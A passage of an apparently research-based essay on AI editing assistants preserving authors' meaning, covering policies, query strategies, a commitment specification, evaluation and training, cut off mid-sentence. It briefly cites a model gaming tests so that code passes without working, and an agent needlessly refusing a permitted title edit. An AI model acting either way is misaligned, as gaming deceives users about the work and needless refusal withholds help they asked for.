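An assistant should usually improve the wording on its own but let the author decide whether to change what the text commits them to. Anthropic, OpenAI, Wikipedia's editors and a large scientific publisher have all written rules that support this. Their rules give less help with how to raise the decision with an author who may be in a hurry and may have asked only for a smoother paragraph.

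### Existing rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". One of its examples is almost exactly this case. A user who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to its content would be too liberal. In another example, the model is fixing one bug in a program and notices others, which it should point out but not necessarily fix. The writing equivalent would be to mention a doubtful statistic while correcting the commas around it.

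Askell and colleagues accept that the model may fall short of these aims. An earlier Claude model with instructions to edit for grammar introduced the reversed comparison in the self-driving car essay.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a stricter rule for tasks that transform a text, such as translating or reformatting it. In the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. In a chat, it may tell the user that other changes are warranted, but it should add no comment when a program will use the output directly.

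OpenAI illustrates the rule with a short function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts with zero as the minimum, so it gives the wrong answer if every number is positive. A model asked to add type annotations should leave this probable bug in place and, in a chat, mention it and suggest a fix.

"Improve this paragraph" is harder, because the user wants changes but hasn't named them. Here the model should follow a more general rule and weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. OpenAI gives this rule less authority than the one against unrequested changes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints from context can override a "guideline", while only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. The rule about questions is a guideline, and the rule against unrequested changes is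 a user-level default. So a user's obvious impatience can stop the model from asking questions, but it doesn't give the model permission to change the user's claims.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits contributors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles, except for translation and suggestions on their own writing. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that volunteer editors adopted the rule on March 20, 2026. A person has to review the suggestions, and the LLM must not add content of its own. The guideline also warns that LLMs can go beyond a request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

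The exception soon became narrower. On March 23, Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it as allowing "refinements". Four days later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it as allowing "basic copyedits". Reorganising a muddled paragraph could count as a refinement, but hardly as a basic copyedit.

Wikipedia's standard, though, is faithfulness to sources rather than to an author's intent. Its editors would have little reason to object if an edit changed what a contributor meant but brought the sentence closer to its source. An author writing an opinion piece has no such outside standard.

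Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, has tried to define where copy editing ends. Its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* exempts "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure and defines it as improving the readability and style of human-written text and removing errors. Enago, a company that sells editing services, gives the rest of the definition in its *Nature AI Guidelines*. The AI may change wording but may not do "generative editorial work", and the authors must agree that the edits reflect their original work.

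The publisher now seems more cautious. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to declare AI copy editing, and *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) puts "extensive copy editing" in an amber category for AI uses that may influence interpretation, framing or emphasis.

The definition is weak because it sorts edits by their purpose. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" can count as a readability edit that affects only the wording, even though it makes the claim more certain. The definition's only safeguard against this is the requirement that authors agree to the edits, which works only if they notice the change.

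### Levels of edit and author queries

Professional editors deal with part of the problem by agreeing beforehand how much to change. In a light edit, they correct errors and leave clumsy sentences alone. A medium edit also tightens the prose, and a heavy edit can rewrite sentences and reorganise passages. *The Chicago Manual of Style* describes a similar range, from mechanical corrections to substantive editing.

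Suppose the resident's draft contains the sentence "The lane which opened in May have probably shortened most trips that people make."

| Level | Edited sentence | What the editor may need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Light | "The lane, which opened in May, has probably shortened most trips that people make." | Is there only one lane? Without the commas, "which opened in May" could pick out one lane among several. |
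| Medium | "The lane, which opened in May, has probably shortened most trips." | Nothing more |
| Heavy | "Most trips have probably been shorter since the lane opened in May." | Did the lane cause this? The new sentence gives only the timing. |

A lighter edit gives the editor fewer chances to change the meaning, but even a pair of commas can change it. Editors therefore need author queries at every level of editing. These are questions they ask the author instead of making a change silently. "Is this the only bus lane? If not, I'll take out the commas" is a good query because it states the problem and a solution, and the resident can answer it in one word.

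Editors usually send their queries along with the edited manuscript, so the author can deal with them in one sitting. An AI assistant can do the same by editing the rest of the draft, leaving the doubtful sentence as it was, and putting its question underneath. OpenAI recommends asking questions and starting the work at the same time where possible. Doing both removes much of the usual objection to asking, which is that the user has to wait.

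### Five possible responses

| Response | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit silently | Spelling, punctuation and wording that leave every commitment alone | The author doesn't know there was anything to check. |
| Edit and flag | The assistant is fairly sure of the intent, but a mistake would matter. | The author skips the flag. |
| Offer alternatives | Several versions are good, and the choice depends on what the author wants. | The author has more to read, and may pick the one that sounds best. |
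| Ask first | The text supports two readings and nothing else settles which is right. | Trivial questions teach the author to stop reading them. |
| Leave the text and comment | The problem lies outside the request, or only the author has the facts. | A sentence that needed work stays as it was. |

OpenAI's advice to weigh a wrong assumption against a question can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an edit fits the author's intent, *m* the probability that the author misses the edit if it doesn't, *L* the cost of a wrong edit that survives, and *c* the time the response takes up. Then

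expected cost = (1 − *p*) × *m* × *L* + *c*

Suppose authors miss 80 percent of wrong silent edits and 30 percent of wrong flagged ones. Reading a flag takes a quarter of a minute. Answering a question takes a minute but removes the risk of a wrong edit. The figures below are in minutes, and all the inputs are invented.

| Edit | Edit silently | Edit and flag | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comma: 98% sure, and a mistake costs half a minute | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
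| Cutting "probably": 98% sure, and a mistake costs an hour | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cutting "probably": 90% sure, and a mistake costs an hour | 4.80 | 2.05 | 1.00 |

Each response has the smallest downside in one row. The last two rows contain the same edit, so an assistant can't choose a response from the type of edit alone.

Flags also get less useful as they multiply. If a draft came back with 40 flags and the author still missed 80 percent of the wrong edits, flagging would be worse than not flagging, because the author would also have spent time on the flags. OpenAI similarly warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything.

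The weakest part of the calculation is *p*, because it comes from the same model that proposes the edit. In the Semantic Audit, one judge noticed that "often" had become "always" but dismissed the change as minor. An assistant that relies on its own judgment of what is minor would make the same mistake. It is safer to treat any change to certainty, quantity, exceptions, causes or recommendations as a change of meaning, however small it seems, and to use *p* only to choose between flagging the edit and asking the author about it.

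### An ambiguous "only"

Suppose the resident writes, "The lane only helps commuters on weekdays", and asks the assistant to fix the grammar. Many style guides advise putting "only" next to the words it limits, which gives two possible corrections:

- "The lane helps commuters only on weekdays." It does nothing for them at weekends.
- "The lane helps only commuters on weekdays." On those days, it does nothing for anyone else.

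The second version would annoy shoppers and schoolchildren who take the bus. A request to correct grammar clearly allows the assistant to move one word, but moving this one means choosing which claim the text makes.

If the next sentence is "At weekends the buses are half empty anyway", the first reading is very likely, and the assistant can move the word and mention the change. Without such a clue, it should leave the sentence alone and ask which version is right. If the request was for a light edit, leaving the sentence alone without asking is also defensible, since most readers would take the original the first way.

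OpenAI generally prefers that a model guess and state its assumption rather than ask a question. In one of its examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. That works because a user who meant Minnesota will see the mistake immediately. Guessing where "only" belongs in a sentence is riskier, because a misplaced "only" looks fine to someone who already knows what the sentence should mean.

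### An overclaim

Suppose the resident writes, "The lane has cut accidents", but the letter's only evidence is that the street had fewer accidents in the two months after the lane opened. "Accidents have fallen since the lane opened" would be easier to defend, because the resident would no longer be claiming that the lane caused the drop.

If the resident asked for better flow, the assistant should keep the original claim and suggest the weaker wording in a comment. The resident may have a safety report that isn't in the letter. In the comment, the assistant could explain that two months of figures don't show what caused the fall, and ask whether the resident has other evidence.

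If the request was "make sure I'm not claiming more than I can show", the resident has asked for this kind of change, so the assistant should make it and flag it. High stakes can also justify a comment the author didn't ask for. An abstract that claims a cause the study can't establish could mislead doctors. The assistant should point this out even if the researcher asked only about spelling, because an extra comment is much less trouble than a published correction.

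One could argue that an assistant shares some responsibility for an overclaim when it polishes the surrounding prose, because the polish makes the claim more convincing. This is a good reason to insist that the assistant flag the overclaim in a comment. It is a weaker reason to soften the claim without permission, since the author signs the text, and a model that tones down every bold claim pushes many authors towards similarly moderate, hedged claims.

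### A factual error

Suppose the letter gives the year of the council's vote as 2019, and the assistant believes it was 2021. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should make sure that factual claims are correct, but it should also leave alone whatever the user didn't ask it to change. The example of the faulty function suggests reconciling these rules by leaving the year as it is and telling the resident that it may be wrong.

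The main argument for leaving an apparent error alone is that the assistant might be wrong. If it does nothing, any error is the resident's own, and they might still catch it. But changing a correct date adds an error to a sentence the resident has no reason to recheck. Local and recent facts are especially risky to correct, because a resident may know more about the council than the model does. A correction can also make a claim no longer match its source, which Wikipedia warns about.

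Some errors need less caution. If the letter gives the right year twice and the wrong one once, the assistant can correct the wrong one and mention the change, because the rest of the letter shows which year the resident meant. Correcting "electrical votes" to "electoral votes" is even safer. But some errors are deliberate and should stay. In "My neighbour told me the vote was in 2019, and I believed her", correcting the date would remove the mistake the resident is describing.

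OpenAI's rule doesn't allow a comment when a program uses the output directly. A grammar button in an email application may have nowhere to display one, so an error in the content would still be there when the corrected email was sent. The button's designers should give the model a place to report problems, since it can't create one itself.

### "Make it more persuasive"

A request to make a text more persuasive permits more changes than a request to correct its grammar. The resident wants the letter to have a stronger effect, so the assistant can reorder it, cut digressions and change the emphasis. OpenAI also allows its models to argue for one side when a user asks, so the letter doesn't have to be balanced. It's harder to tell whether the resident has also agreed to claim more.

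These two rewrites of the resident's sentence treat that question differently:

- "Please ask cyclists before you make the new bus lane permanent. I think it probably shortens most trips, but they tell me they feel less safe."
- "Please ask cyclists before you make the new bus lane permanent. It shortens trips, but it has put them in danger."

The first puts the request at the front, where a busy councillor will see it, and leaves every claim unchanged. The second is punchier, but it turns a guess about the trips into a fact and a report of feelings into a claim about danger that the resident has no accident figures to support.

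In this case, the assistant would do best to put the first version in the letter and offer a bolder one separately, explaining that it makes two claims the resident would have to support. A bolder version that drops only "probably" would be a reasonable third option. Some people want to sound more certain than they are, and they are entitled to, but the assistant shouldn't assume this from the word "persuasive". Röttger and colleagues found that most writers objected to seeming more extreme.

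An assistant that invents a statistic or a witness has not carried out the request. Askell and colleagues describe a user who asks for changes to code so that its tests pass. If the model can't find a proper solution, it should tell the user rather than write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Inventing evidence for a persuasive letter is a similar shortcut. If the resident's evidence is thin, the assistant should suggest what evidence would help.

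A developer can't rely on a prompt instruction to get this behaviour, because telling the model not to distort a writer's stance had no statistically significant effect in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

### A hedge that disappeared four rounds ago

Suppose the assistant cut "probably" in round two because the sentence read better without it. In round four, the resident asked for a stronger ending, and the assistant added, "A lane that saves people time deserves a fair trial." In round six, while shortening the letter, the assistant compares it with the first draft and finds that "probably" is missing.

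Restoring the word silently would be a second unrequested change, and the new ending would then rely on a confident claim that is no longer in the letter. Saying nothing would be worse, because the letter is nearly ready to send. OpenAI tells its models to acknowledge significant errors and unexpected side effects as soon as they can, and then to correct course or ask for guidance. The assistant should say that it removed the word in round two, show the original sentence next to the current one, and point out that the ending depends on which version the author chooses.

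How the assistant should raise the matter depends on what happened in round two. If the resident saw both wordings together and picked the shorter one, they have adopted the firmer claim, and asking again would be tiresome. If they only accepted the letter as a whole, they may never have noticed the change. The assistant needs a record to tell these situations apart and may not have one. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may drop part of a very long conversation without the user knowing, so both the first draft and the choice in round two could be missing by round six. Software that stores the baseline text and the author's decisions outside the conversation would avoid this.

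By round six, the resident has read the unhedged sentence several times and may have grown more confident without learning anything new. If the assistant asked "Are you sure about this claim?", they would probably say yes without much thought. Showing them the old wording at least reminds them that they once doubted the claim. They can still choose the new sentence if they prefer it.

An interruption at this stage is unwelcome but cheap. After the letter has gone, the only remedy is a second letter.

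### Should an editor change as little as possible?

Some people think an editor should by default leave a correct but plain sentence as it is, and should have a justification for every change. The author knows things the editor doesn't, such as how they took a measurement and what the council has already heard from them. Authors also have to check the editor's changes, and they are not very good at it. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues left most AI paragraphs as they were, and students in the study by Tao and colleagues often accepted deliberately bad suggestions. If authors miss most unwelcome changes, the reliable way to protect their intent is to make fewer changes.

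Others argue that an editor who corrects only the wording isn't helping enough. People bring a draft to an editor because it isn't working, and fixing the commas won't make a confused argument clear. Skilled editors, including the experts in Faigley and Witte's study, work on meaning as well as wording, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually preferred the AI version. Overly cautious editing also harms some people more than others. A researcher writing in a third language may lose a publication over prose that a native speaker could fix in an afternoon. Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about helpfulness in general, writing that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and that users are adults who can decide what is good for them.

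Both sides agree that the author should decide, but they disagree about whether approving an edit counts as deciding. If the resident sees that "shortens most trips" replaced "probably shortens most trips" and accepts it, the case for improvement is very strong, and an editor who refuses to offer the sentence is being paternalistic. The case is much weaker if the resident accepts a whole page that reads nicely, because nobody can adopt a claim they haven't noticed. The evidence suggests that ordinary use is closer to the second situation.

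Counting changed words is also a bad way to measure restraint, since an assistant can reverse a claim by changing one word or rewrite heavily without changing any claim. A default that limits how much an assistant changes the author's commitments would protect the author better than a limit on changes to wording, and it would still allow a great deal of improvement.

The amount of rewording still matters, because it affects how easily anyone can check the commitments. In the Semantic Audit, AI judges approved far more altered claims when the text around them had also changed. A person comparing two versions of a heavily reworded page probably has the same difficulty. So the case for a light edit is strongest when the author has little time to check the result line by line.

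Instead of guessing each time, an assistant can ask once, before the first round, whether the resident wants corrections only or a fuller rewrite, and whether to keep expressions of doubt such as "probably". If answering takes half a minute and the answer holds for ten rounds, that adds three seconds a round. OpenAI recommends something similar for longer tasks, where the model and the user agree at the start what the model may do and when it must stop for approval. If the resident's preferences change later, they can revise their earlier answer.

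### Interfaces that help authors review edits

In a chat, the assistant often returns a complete new version, and the author has to find the changes without help. InkSync, the editing system described earlier, places suggested edits in the document so that the author can accept or reject each one. In two usability studies, people edited more accurately and efficiently with InkSync than with a standard chat interface. The efficiency is encouraging because people usually complain that reviewing edits takes too long. Some of the time saved may come from not having to copy text between a chat window and a document.

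InkSync's warnings about new information wouldn't flag the deletion of "probably". An interface for preserving intent would also need to mark deletions that make a claim stronger or broader.

Showing edits separately is not enough to make people think about them. Some students in the study by Tao and colleagues accepted every suggestion, even though they could reject each one individually. Requiring a written reason made students more selective, but people won't write one for every small edit, so it makes sense to require reasons only for the few edits that change a commitment. General warnings require less effort from the author but had no measurable effect in the experiments described earlier.

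An interface could therefore sort the edits, letting the author accept the harmless ones together and showing the rest one at a time. Suppose a round contains 40 edits, three of which change the meaning, and an author who reviews all 40 catches half of those three. On average, 1.5 survive. Now suppose software sorts the edits first, and the author catches 90 percent of the harmful ones it shows them but none of those it puts in the harmless pile. If the software wrongly puts a share *f* of the harmful edits in that pile, the average number that survive is

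3*f* + 0.1 × 3(1 − *f*)

Sorting helps only if *f* is below about 44 percent. The Semantic Audit gives a rough idea of whether current models would stay below that threshold, although its judges assessed whole passages rather than lists of edits. Gemma wrongly approved 24 percent of the reworded passages when it had a checklist, a rate that would leave about 0.95 harmful edits. Without the checklist, it approved 79 percent, which would leave about 2.4, so the author would be better off with no sorting.

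The description of each edit could matter as much as the sorting. "Improved concision" accurately describes cutting "probably", but it gives the resident no reason to check the edit. They would know what they were agreeing to if the description were "Now states as fact that the lane shortens most trips". Descriptions like this should especially help people writing in a second language, who may not feel the difference between "may" and "might well" but can easily say how sure they are.

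There is much less evidence on clarifying questions. The editing experiments covered so far tested suggestions, warnings and written reasons, so they don't show whether a question from the assistant leads to a text closer to what the author meant. A question such as "Does the lane help commuters only on weekdays, or only commuters?" does have an advantage over a suggested edit, because it has no default answer that the author can accept without reading it. The assistant removes that advantage if it adds a default such as "I'd suggest the first".

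## How could intent preservation be specified and tested?

An assistant could keep a short specification of what the author wants to preserve, and developers could test whether the assistant's edits follow it. The specification described here combines evidence from earlier sections with several published proposals, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Those proposals each cover part of the problem. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "intent specification" to mean a document that records a user's goals and requirements and guides the AI's decisions. The user can read and edit it. The paper's examples are mostly game designs and instructions for coding agents. For writing, *CoWriter* (2026) has the assistant and the author agree on length, format, tone, topics the text must cover and topics it must avoid. *From Intention to Text* (2026) describes WriteFlow, a tool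 that links an author's goals to the relevant passages. Several participants liked being able to change their plans at any stage, but some found the long written feedback tiring, which is a good reason to keep a specification short.

A goal such as "persuade the council to consult cyclists" doesn't settle whether an editor may delete "probably". The edit contracts in *RevGuard* are more precise. Each contract has six parts:

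*C* = (*v*, *R*, *W*, *A*, *B*, *P*)

Here *v* is the version of the document that the contract applies to, *R* is what the agent may read, *W* is what it may write, *A* is the set of files it may change, *B* is the maximum number of changed lines, and *P* is a list of exact fragments that must survive. For example, an agent changing a paper's title may alter up to two lines of one file and must keep the author's name and two section labels.

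Protecting exact wording works better for labels than for prose. Protecting the words "probably shortens" would stop an assistant from writing "is likely to shorten", and a limit on changed lines would still let it delete "not". A specification for prose therefore has to protect the author's commitments, however they are worded.

### The parts of a specification

| Part | What it records | Who supplies it | When it changes |
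|---|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | Whether the assistant may correct, reword, shorten, reorder or add | The author, in each request | With every new request |
| Protected commitments | Each claim, with its certainty, scope and precision, plus the text's stance and requests | The assistant drafts the list and the author corrects it | When the author changes their mind or knowingly accepts a change |
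| Baseline text | The wording to compare each sentence with | The author's first draft | One sentence at a time, when the author rewrites it or chooses new wording beside the old |
| Tolerances | How far each layer of intent may move from the baseline | The developer sets defaults and the author adjusts them | When the author says so |
| Point of asking | Which changes need the author's answer before they enter the text | The developer sets a minimum and the author can add to it | When the author wants more or fewer questions |

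If *B* is now the baseline text and *T<sub>n</sub>* is the draft after *n* rounds, the draft passes when

*c*(*T<sub>n</sub>*) = *c*(*B*) for every protected commitment *c*, and

*d<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*B*, *T<sub>n</sub>*) ≤ *τ<sub>ℓ</sub>* for every layer *ℓ* that has a tolerance.

In the first condition, *c*(*T*) is what a draft says on one point, such as that a result is "probable". This condition must hold for every point, because an average could hide a reversed recommendation. In the second, *d<sub>ℓ</sub>* measures how much a layer such as voice has changed, and *τ<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the largest change the author will accept.

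By default, the assistant should not change the author's claims, the strength of those claims or the author's stance. It can have some freedom with voice and emphasis, depending on the request. CoWriter sensibly tells its assistant to do exactly what the user named when a request says "just", "only" or "fix", and to make these narrow edits without asking for confirmation.

The layers need separate tolerances because an edit can preserve one and greatly weaken another. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four small open models polish messages that people had rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness. A model trained to recognise these qualities then ranked the polished messages. When Llama 3.1 8B did the polishing, the correlation between these rankings and the human ratings fell to 42 percent of its original value for hostility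 and 67 percent for politeness. Polishing hardly changed how well the trained model could identify a message's topic and whether it was positive or negative.

The author should set how much hostility an edit may remove. People often ask for polish to remove hostility, but a resident who is furious after a near miss with a bus may want the council to notice. Readers can't fully recover the hostility that polishing removes. When Chen and Chen retrained their model on polished messages, it recovered only 39 percent of the lost information about hostility, because messages that had differed greatly in hostility had become nearly identical.

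The assistant should measure changes in voice against the first draft. *Voice Under Revision* found that telling a model to preserve the author's voice made its changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction, so they could still add up over repeated edits.

A specification can also be too strict. In RevGuard's main test, agents completed 46 of 48 edits under contracts a model wrote from the instructions, and 44 of 48 under tighter contracts the task's author wrote. The paper takes this as a sign that tight contracts cause needless refusals, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four failures under the tighter contracts was an agent cancelling a safe edit. One of the model's contracts is a clearer example. It protected a line containing the title the user wanted to replace, and one agent then refused to change it. When a request conflicts with a protected commitment, the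 assistant should ask the author which to follow.

### A paragraph over three rounds

Suppose the resident writes a new letter:

> The new bus lane has probably cut most commuters' journeys by about five minutes. Cyclists tell me they feel less safe on the hill. I haven't decided whether the lane should stay, so please ask them before you vote in June. Either way, thank you for trying it.

The assistant lists seven commitments, and the resident confirms them:

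1. The lane has shortened journeys.
2. This is probable, not certain.
3. It applies to most commuters.
4. The saving is approximately five minutes.
5. Cyclists have told the resident that they feel less safe on the hill.
6. The resident is undecided about the lane.
7. The council should ask cyclists before it votes in June.

The resident also wants the letter to stay friendly and informal. The first draft is the baseline, and the assistant must ask before changing any of the seven commitments. An editing model proposes changes, and a checker compares them with the specification before any are applied to the letter.

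| Request | Proposed edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: "Fix the grammar and smooth it out." | "I haven't decided whether" becomes "I'm undecided about whether" | Accept. The stance and the informal voice survive. |
| | "about five minutes" becomes "five minutes" | Reject. This changes commitment 4. |
| Round 2: "Make it shorter." | "I'm undecided about whether the lane should stay" becomes "I'm undecided about the lane" | Accept. |
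| | "Cyclists tell me they feel less safe" becomes "Cyclists are less safe" | Reject. This changes commitment 5. |
| Round 3: "I've talked to more cyclists and now I think the lane should go. Change that and make it flow." | "I'm undecided about the lane" becomes "I think the lane should go" | Accept. The resident has authorised a change to commitment 6. |
| | "has probably cut most commuters' journeys" becomes "may have cut some commuters' journeys" | Reject. This changes commitments 2 and 3. |
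| | "please ask them before you vote" stays | Ask whether the resident still wants this. |
| | "Either way" stays | Remove it and tell the resident. It no longer makes sense. |

The resident answers that the council should still ask cyclists first. The letter now reads:

> The new bus lane has probably cut most commuters' journeys by about five minutes, but cyclists tell me they feel less safe on the hill. I think the lane should go, but please ask them before you vote in June. Thank you for trying it.

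The new stance becomes the baseline for commitment 6, while the other commitments keep their original baseline. Otherwise, the checker might accept the weaker claim about journey times as part of the resident's change of mind, even though the resident hasn't changed their mind about how much time the lane saves. Weakening that claim is tempting because it makes the letter more one-sided and therefore more coherent.

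"Either way" is the opposite problem, a phrase that should change because something else has. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models find such phrases in artificial research papers. If a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, for example, a sentence calling it "neither tiny nor sprawling" may need to change too, although it contains no number. The best of five systems correctly updated 70.5 percent of the sentences with such indirect wording, and the worst updated 14.8 percent. Asking the best model to write a plan first lowered its score to 55.5 percent.

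Showing the author the consequences of a change before making it may work better. Vaithilingam and colleagues gave 12 people a tool that could either flag conflicts with a new requirement or revise everything at once. Half chose to flag the conflicts first and resolve them one by one. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload than with ChatGPT's canvas, though a study this small could easily miss a difference.

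### Four sources of truth

To test an assistant, a researcher needs a way to tell whether an edit changed what the author meant. Researchers can use four sources of evidence to answer different questions.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted edits | Whether a checker catches a known change | How often real editors make that change, or whether the author would mind |
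| The author's own later revision | What the author chose to change, and by how much | Whether the author would have welcomed a different edit |
| Reversible edits | Whether content survives a long series of edits | What happens after "improve the style", which no instruction can reverse |
| Authors' judgements collected before they see the AI's version | Whether the edited text matches the author's stated view | Details the author didn't think to state, or intentions they formed later |

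Planting edits is the clearest way to test a checker, but the test also needs harmless edits. *Same Change, Different Meaning* recommends that these resemble the valid rewrites a system should accept. Researchers can also plant errors for the assistant to correct. If they add three grammatical mistakes to a clean paragraph, they know the smallest sufficient correction and can see what else the assistant changes.

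An author's own revision is useful for judging a model's revision of the same draft. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, students and models worked from the same drafts and comments, so their revisions can be compared directly. But a student might overlook a good change or develop a new opinion while revising, so this comparison is better for evaluating groups of revisions than for marking a particular edit wrong.

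Laban and colleagues used reversible edits. With this method, a second edit can accidentally repair damage from the first, and the researcher has to check that the assistant attempted the task.

Authors' own judgements are the most direct way to assess whether intent was preserved, if researchers collect them early enough. Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement and explain their opinion before showing them an AI paragraph. By contrast, Baumler and colleagues' participants judged their edited drafts afterwards and often felt that the drafts represented their personal style, although a style model's results suggested otherwise. However, asking early may also influence writers, since stating a view may make someone hold on to it more firmly.

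A good evaluation could combine these sources. Authors would write a draft, record their position and confirm a list of commitments. An assistant would then edit the draft for ten rounds in response to varied requests. For half the authors, researchers would secretly insert edits that change the meaning and paraphrases that preserve it, to measure the checker's errors. They would use the other half to measure how often the assistant changes meaning on its own.

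A week later, the authors would see pairs of old and new sentences, unlabeled and in random order. For each pair, they would say whether the two sentences make the same commitment and which one they would sign. Both questions are needed because an author can prefer a sentence that means something different. Independent readers would judge the same pairs, in case the authors' own views had changed.

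### Two error rates and a measure of improvement

The evaluation should report two rates:

missed changes = (meaning-changing edits approved) / (all meaning-changing edits)

needless objections = (sound edits blocked or queried) / (all sound edits)

A checker that rejects every edit misses no changes, but its rate of needless objections is 100 percent. An assistant could avoid both errors by proposing no edits, so declining to make a sound correction that the author requested should count as a needless objection. Kruthof's EditPropBench includes similar safeguards, such as dummy editors that return the text unchanged, delete most of it or only add hedges, to confirm that none of them scores well.

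False warnings matter even when their rate looks low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits change the author's meaning, and a checker catches 15 of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the 980 sound edits, that adds 49 false warnings. About three-quarters of its warnings would then be wrong, and the author would soon stop reading them.

The evaluation also needs a measure of improvement, such as the share of planted errors the assistant corrects, or how often readers who don't know which version is which find the new one clearer. Researchers should report this measure separately from the error rates, because in a combined score smoother prose could offset a reversed claim.

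Small rates of missed changes matter because they accumulate. Suppose 10 percent of rounds introduce a change of meaning, and the checker misses a quarter of these changes. The chance that one gets through in any given round is 2.5 percent. If the rounds are independent, the chance that at least one survives 20 rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.25)<sup>20</sup> = 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup> ≈ 40 percent

| Rounds that change the meaning | Changes the checker misses | Chance that at least one survives 20 rounds |
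|---|---|---|
| 10% | All (no checker) | 88% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 25% | 10% |

The last two rows show that developers can get the same benefit from a better checker or a more careful editor. Reducing the risk to 5 percent without improving the editor would require a checker that misses at most about 2.6 percent of changes.

Real errors probably cluster in certain documents. If half of all letters had a 5 percent chance of a surviving change in each round and the rest had none, the average would still be 2.5 percent per round, but about 32 percent of letters would end up with a surviving change instead of 40 percent.

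The calculation also assumes that the checker has only one chance to catch each change. A checker that compares every draft with a fixed baseline gets another chance in each later round. If its mistakes were independent from round to round, the risk after 20 rounds would fall from 40 percent to about 3 percent. However, a model that dismisses the loss of "about" as minor in round 5 will probably do so again in round 6, so the benefit could be much smaller. Using a different model for some of the checks might help, if it doesn't miss the same changes.

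### Benchmarks and training methods

Recent benchmarks for faithful editing mostly cover grammar and computer code, where it is easier to say which changes were necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest repair. They measured unnecessary editing as

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

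where *C* is the faulty program, *M* is the model's repair, *G* is the smallest repair, and *d* is the share of the code that differs. In one case, a one-line change would have fixed the program, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines.

Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. This worked better than Röttger and colleagues' instruction to preserve a writer's stance, probably because keeping existing text is easier than controlling what readers will infer from new text.

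Instructions have been less successful for grammar. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when told to make minimal edits, scored 64.91 on a standard test of English learners' writing, 13.79 points below the best single model trained for the task. The score rewards matching experts' corrections and penalises unnecessary edits more heavily than missed ones. The paper suggests that such prompts fail partly because they state a goal but not which edits are allowed, which supports listing those edits in a specification.

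Another approach is to filter a model's edits after it has made them. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a method that generates several corrections of the same text with one model and keeps only the edits that recur. If three versions all correct the verb in "time and energy is" but only one replaces "big" with "substantial", the filter keeps the grammatical correction and drops the synonym. This requires no training, but it can't remove an unwanted edit that the model makes in most versions, such as deleting "probably".

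*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) lets a model over-correct and then removes the excess corrections. Asking the model to balance too many corrections against too few lowered its performance, so removing the excess needs a separate method.

Training can make restraint more reliable. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to repair code in four ways, then tested it on the kinds of fault it had seen in training and on new ones.

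| Training method | Working repairs, familiar faults | Working repairs, new faults | Excess editing, new faults | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer the smallest working repair to the largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
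| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for excess editing | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Training the model to imitate the smallest repairs worked only for familiar faults. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries repairs and receives a score for each, gave the best overall result. A working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess editing, and a failed repair scored −0.2, so a working repair with excess editing above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. When the score depended only on whether the code worked, excess editing was 0.189, nearly four times as high as when the score also penalized it.

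This method can't transfer directly to prose, because no test can establish whether a letter works in the way that tests can for a program. A penalty on the amount of editing would also be tiny for deleting "probably", even though the deletion commits the author to a stronger claim. A reward for editing prose should instead penalise changes to what the author has committed to, which requires a checker good enough to find those changes during training.

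In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to make hostile or unclear arguments more suitable for discussion. Their reward combined the quality of the whole argument with the share of edits that stayed close to the original sentence's meaning, read fluently and resembled human edits in form. That share rose from 54 to 67 percent.

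When the researchers applied the model for 11 rounds, the share of edits that passed the check for similarity to the sentences they changed fell by only 0.07, but the similarity between the original and final arguments fell by 0.24. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that the text drifted towards a generic acceptable style at the expense of its original intent. Their reward checked each edit locally and had no term for distance from the first draft.

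*RLDE* (2026), another reinforcement learning system for editing documents, has a similar gap. Its penalty for changing the meaning is

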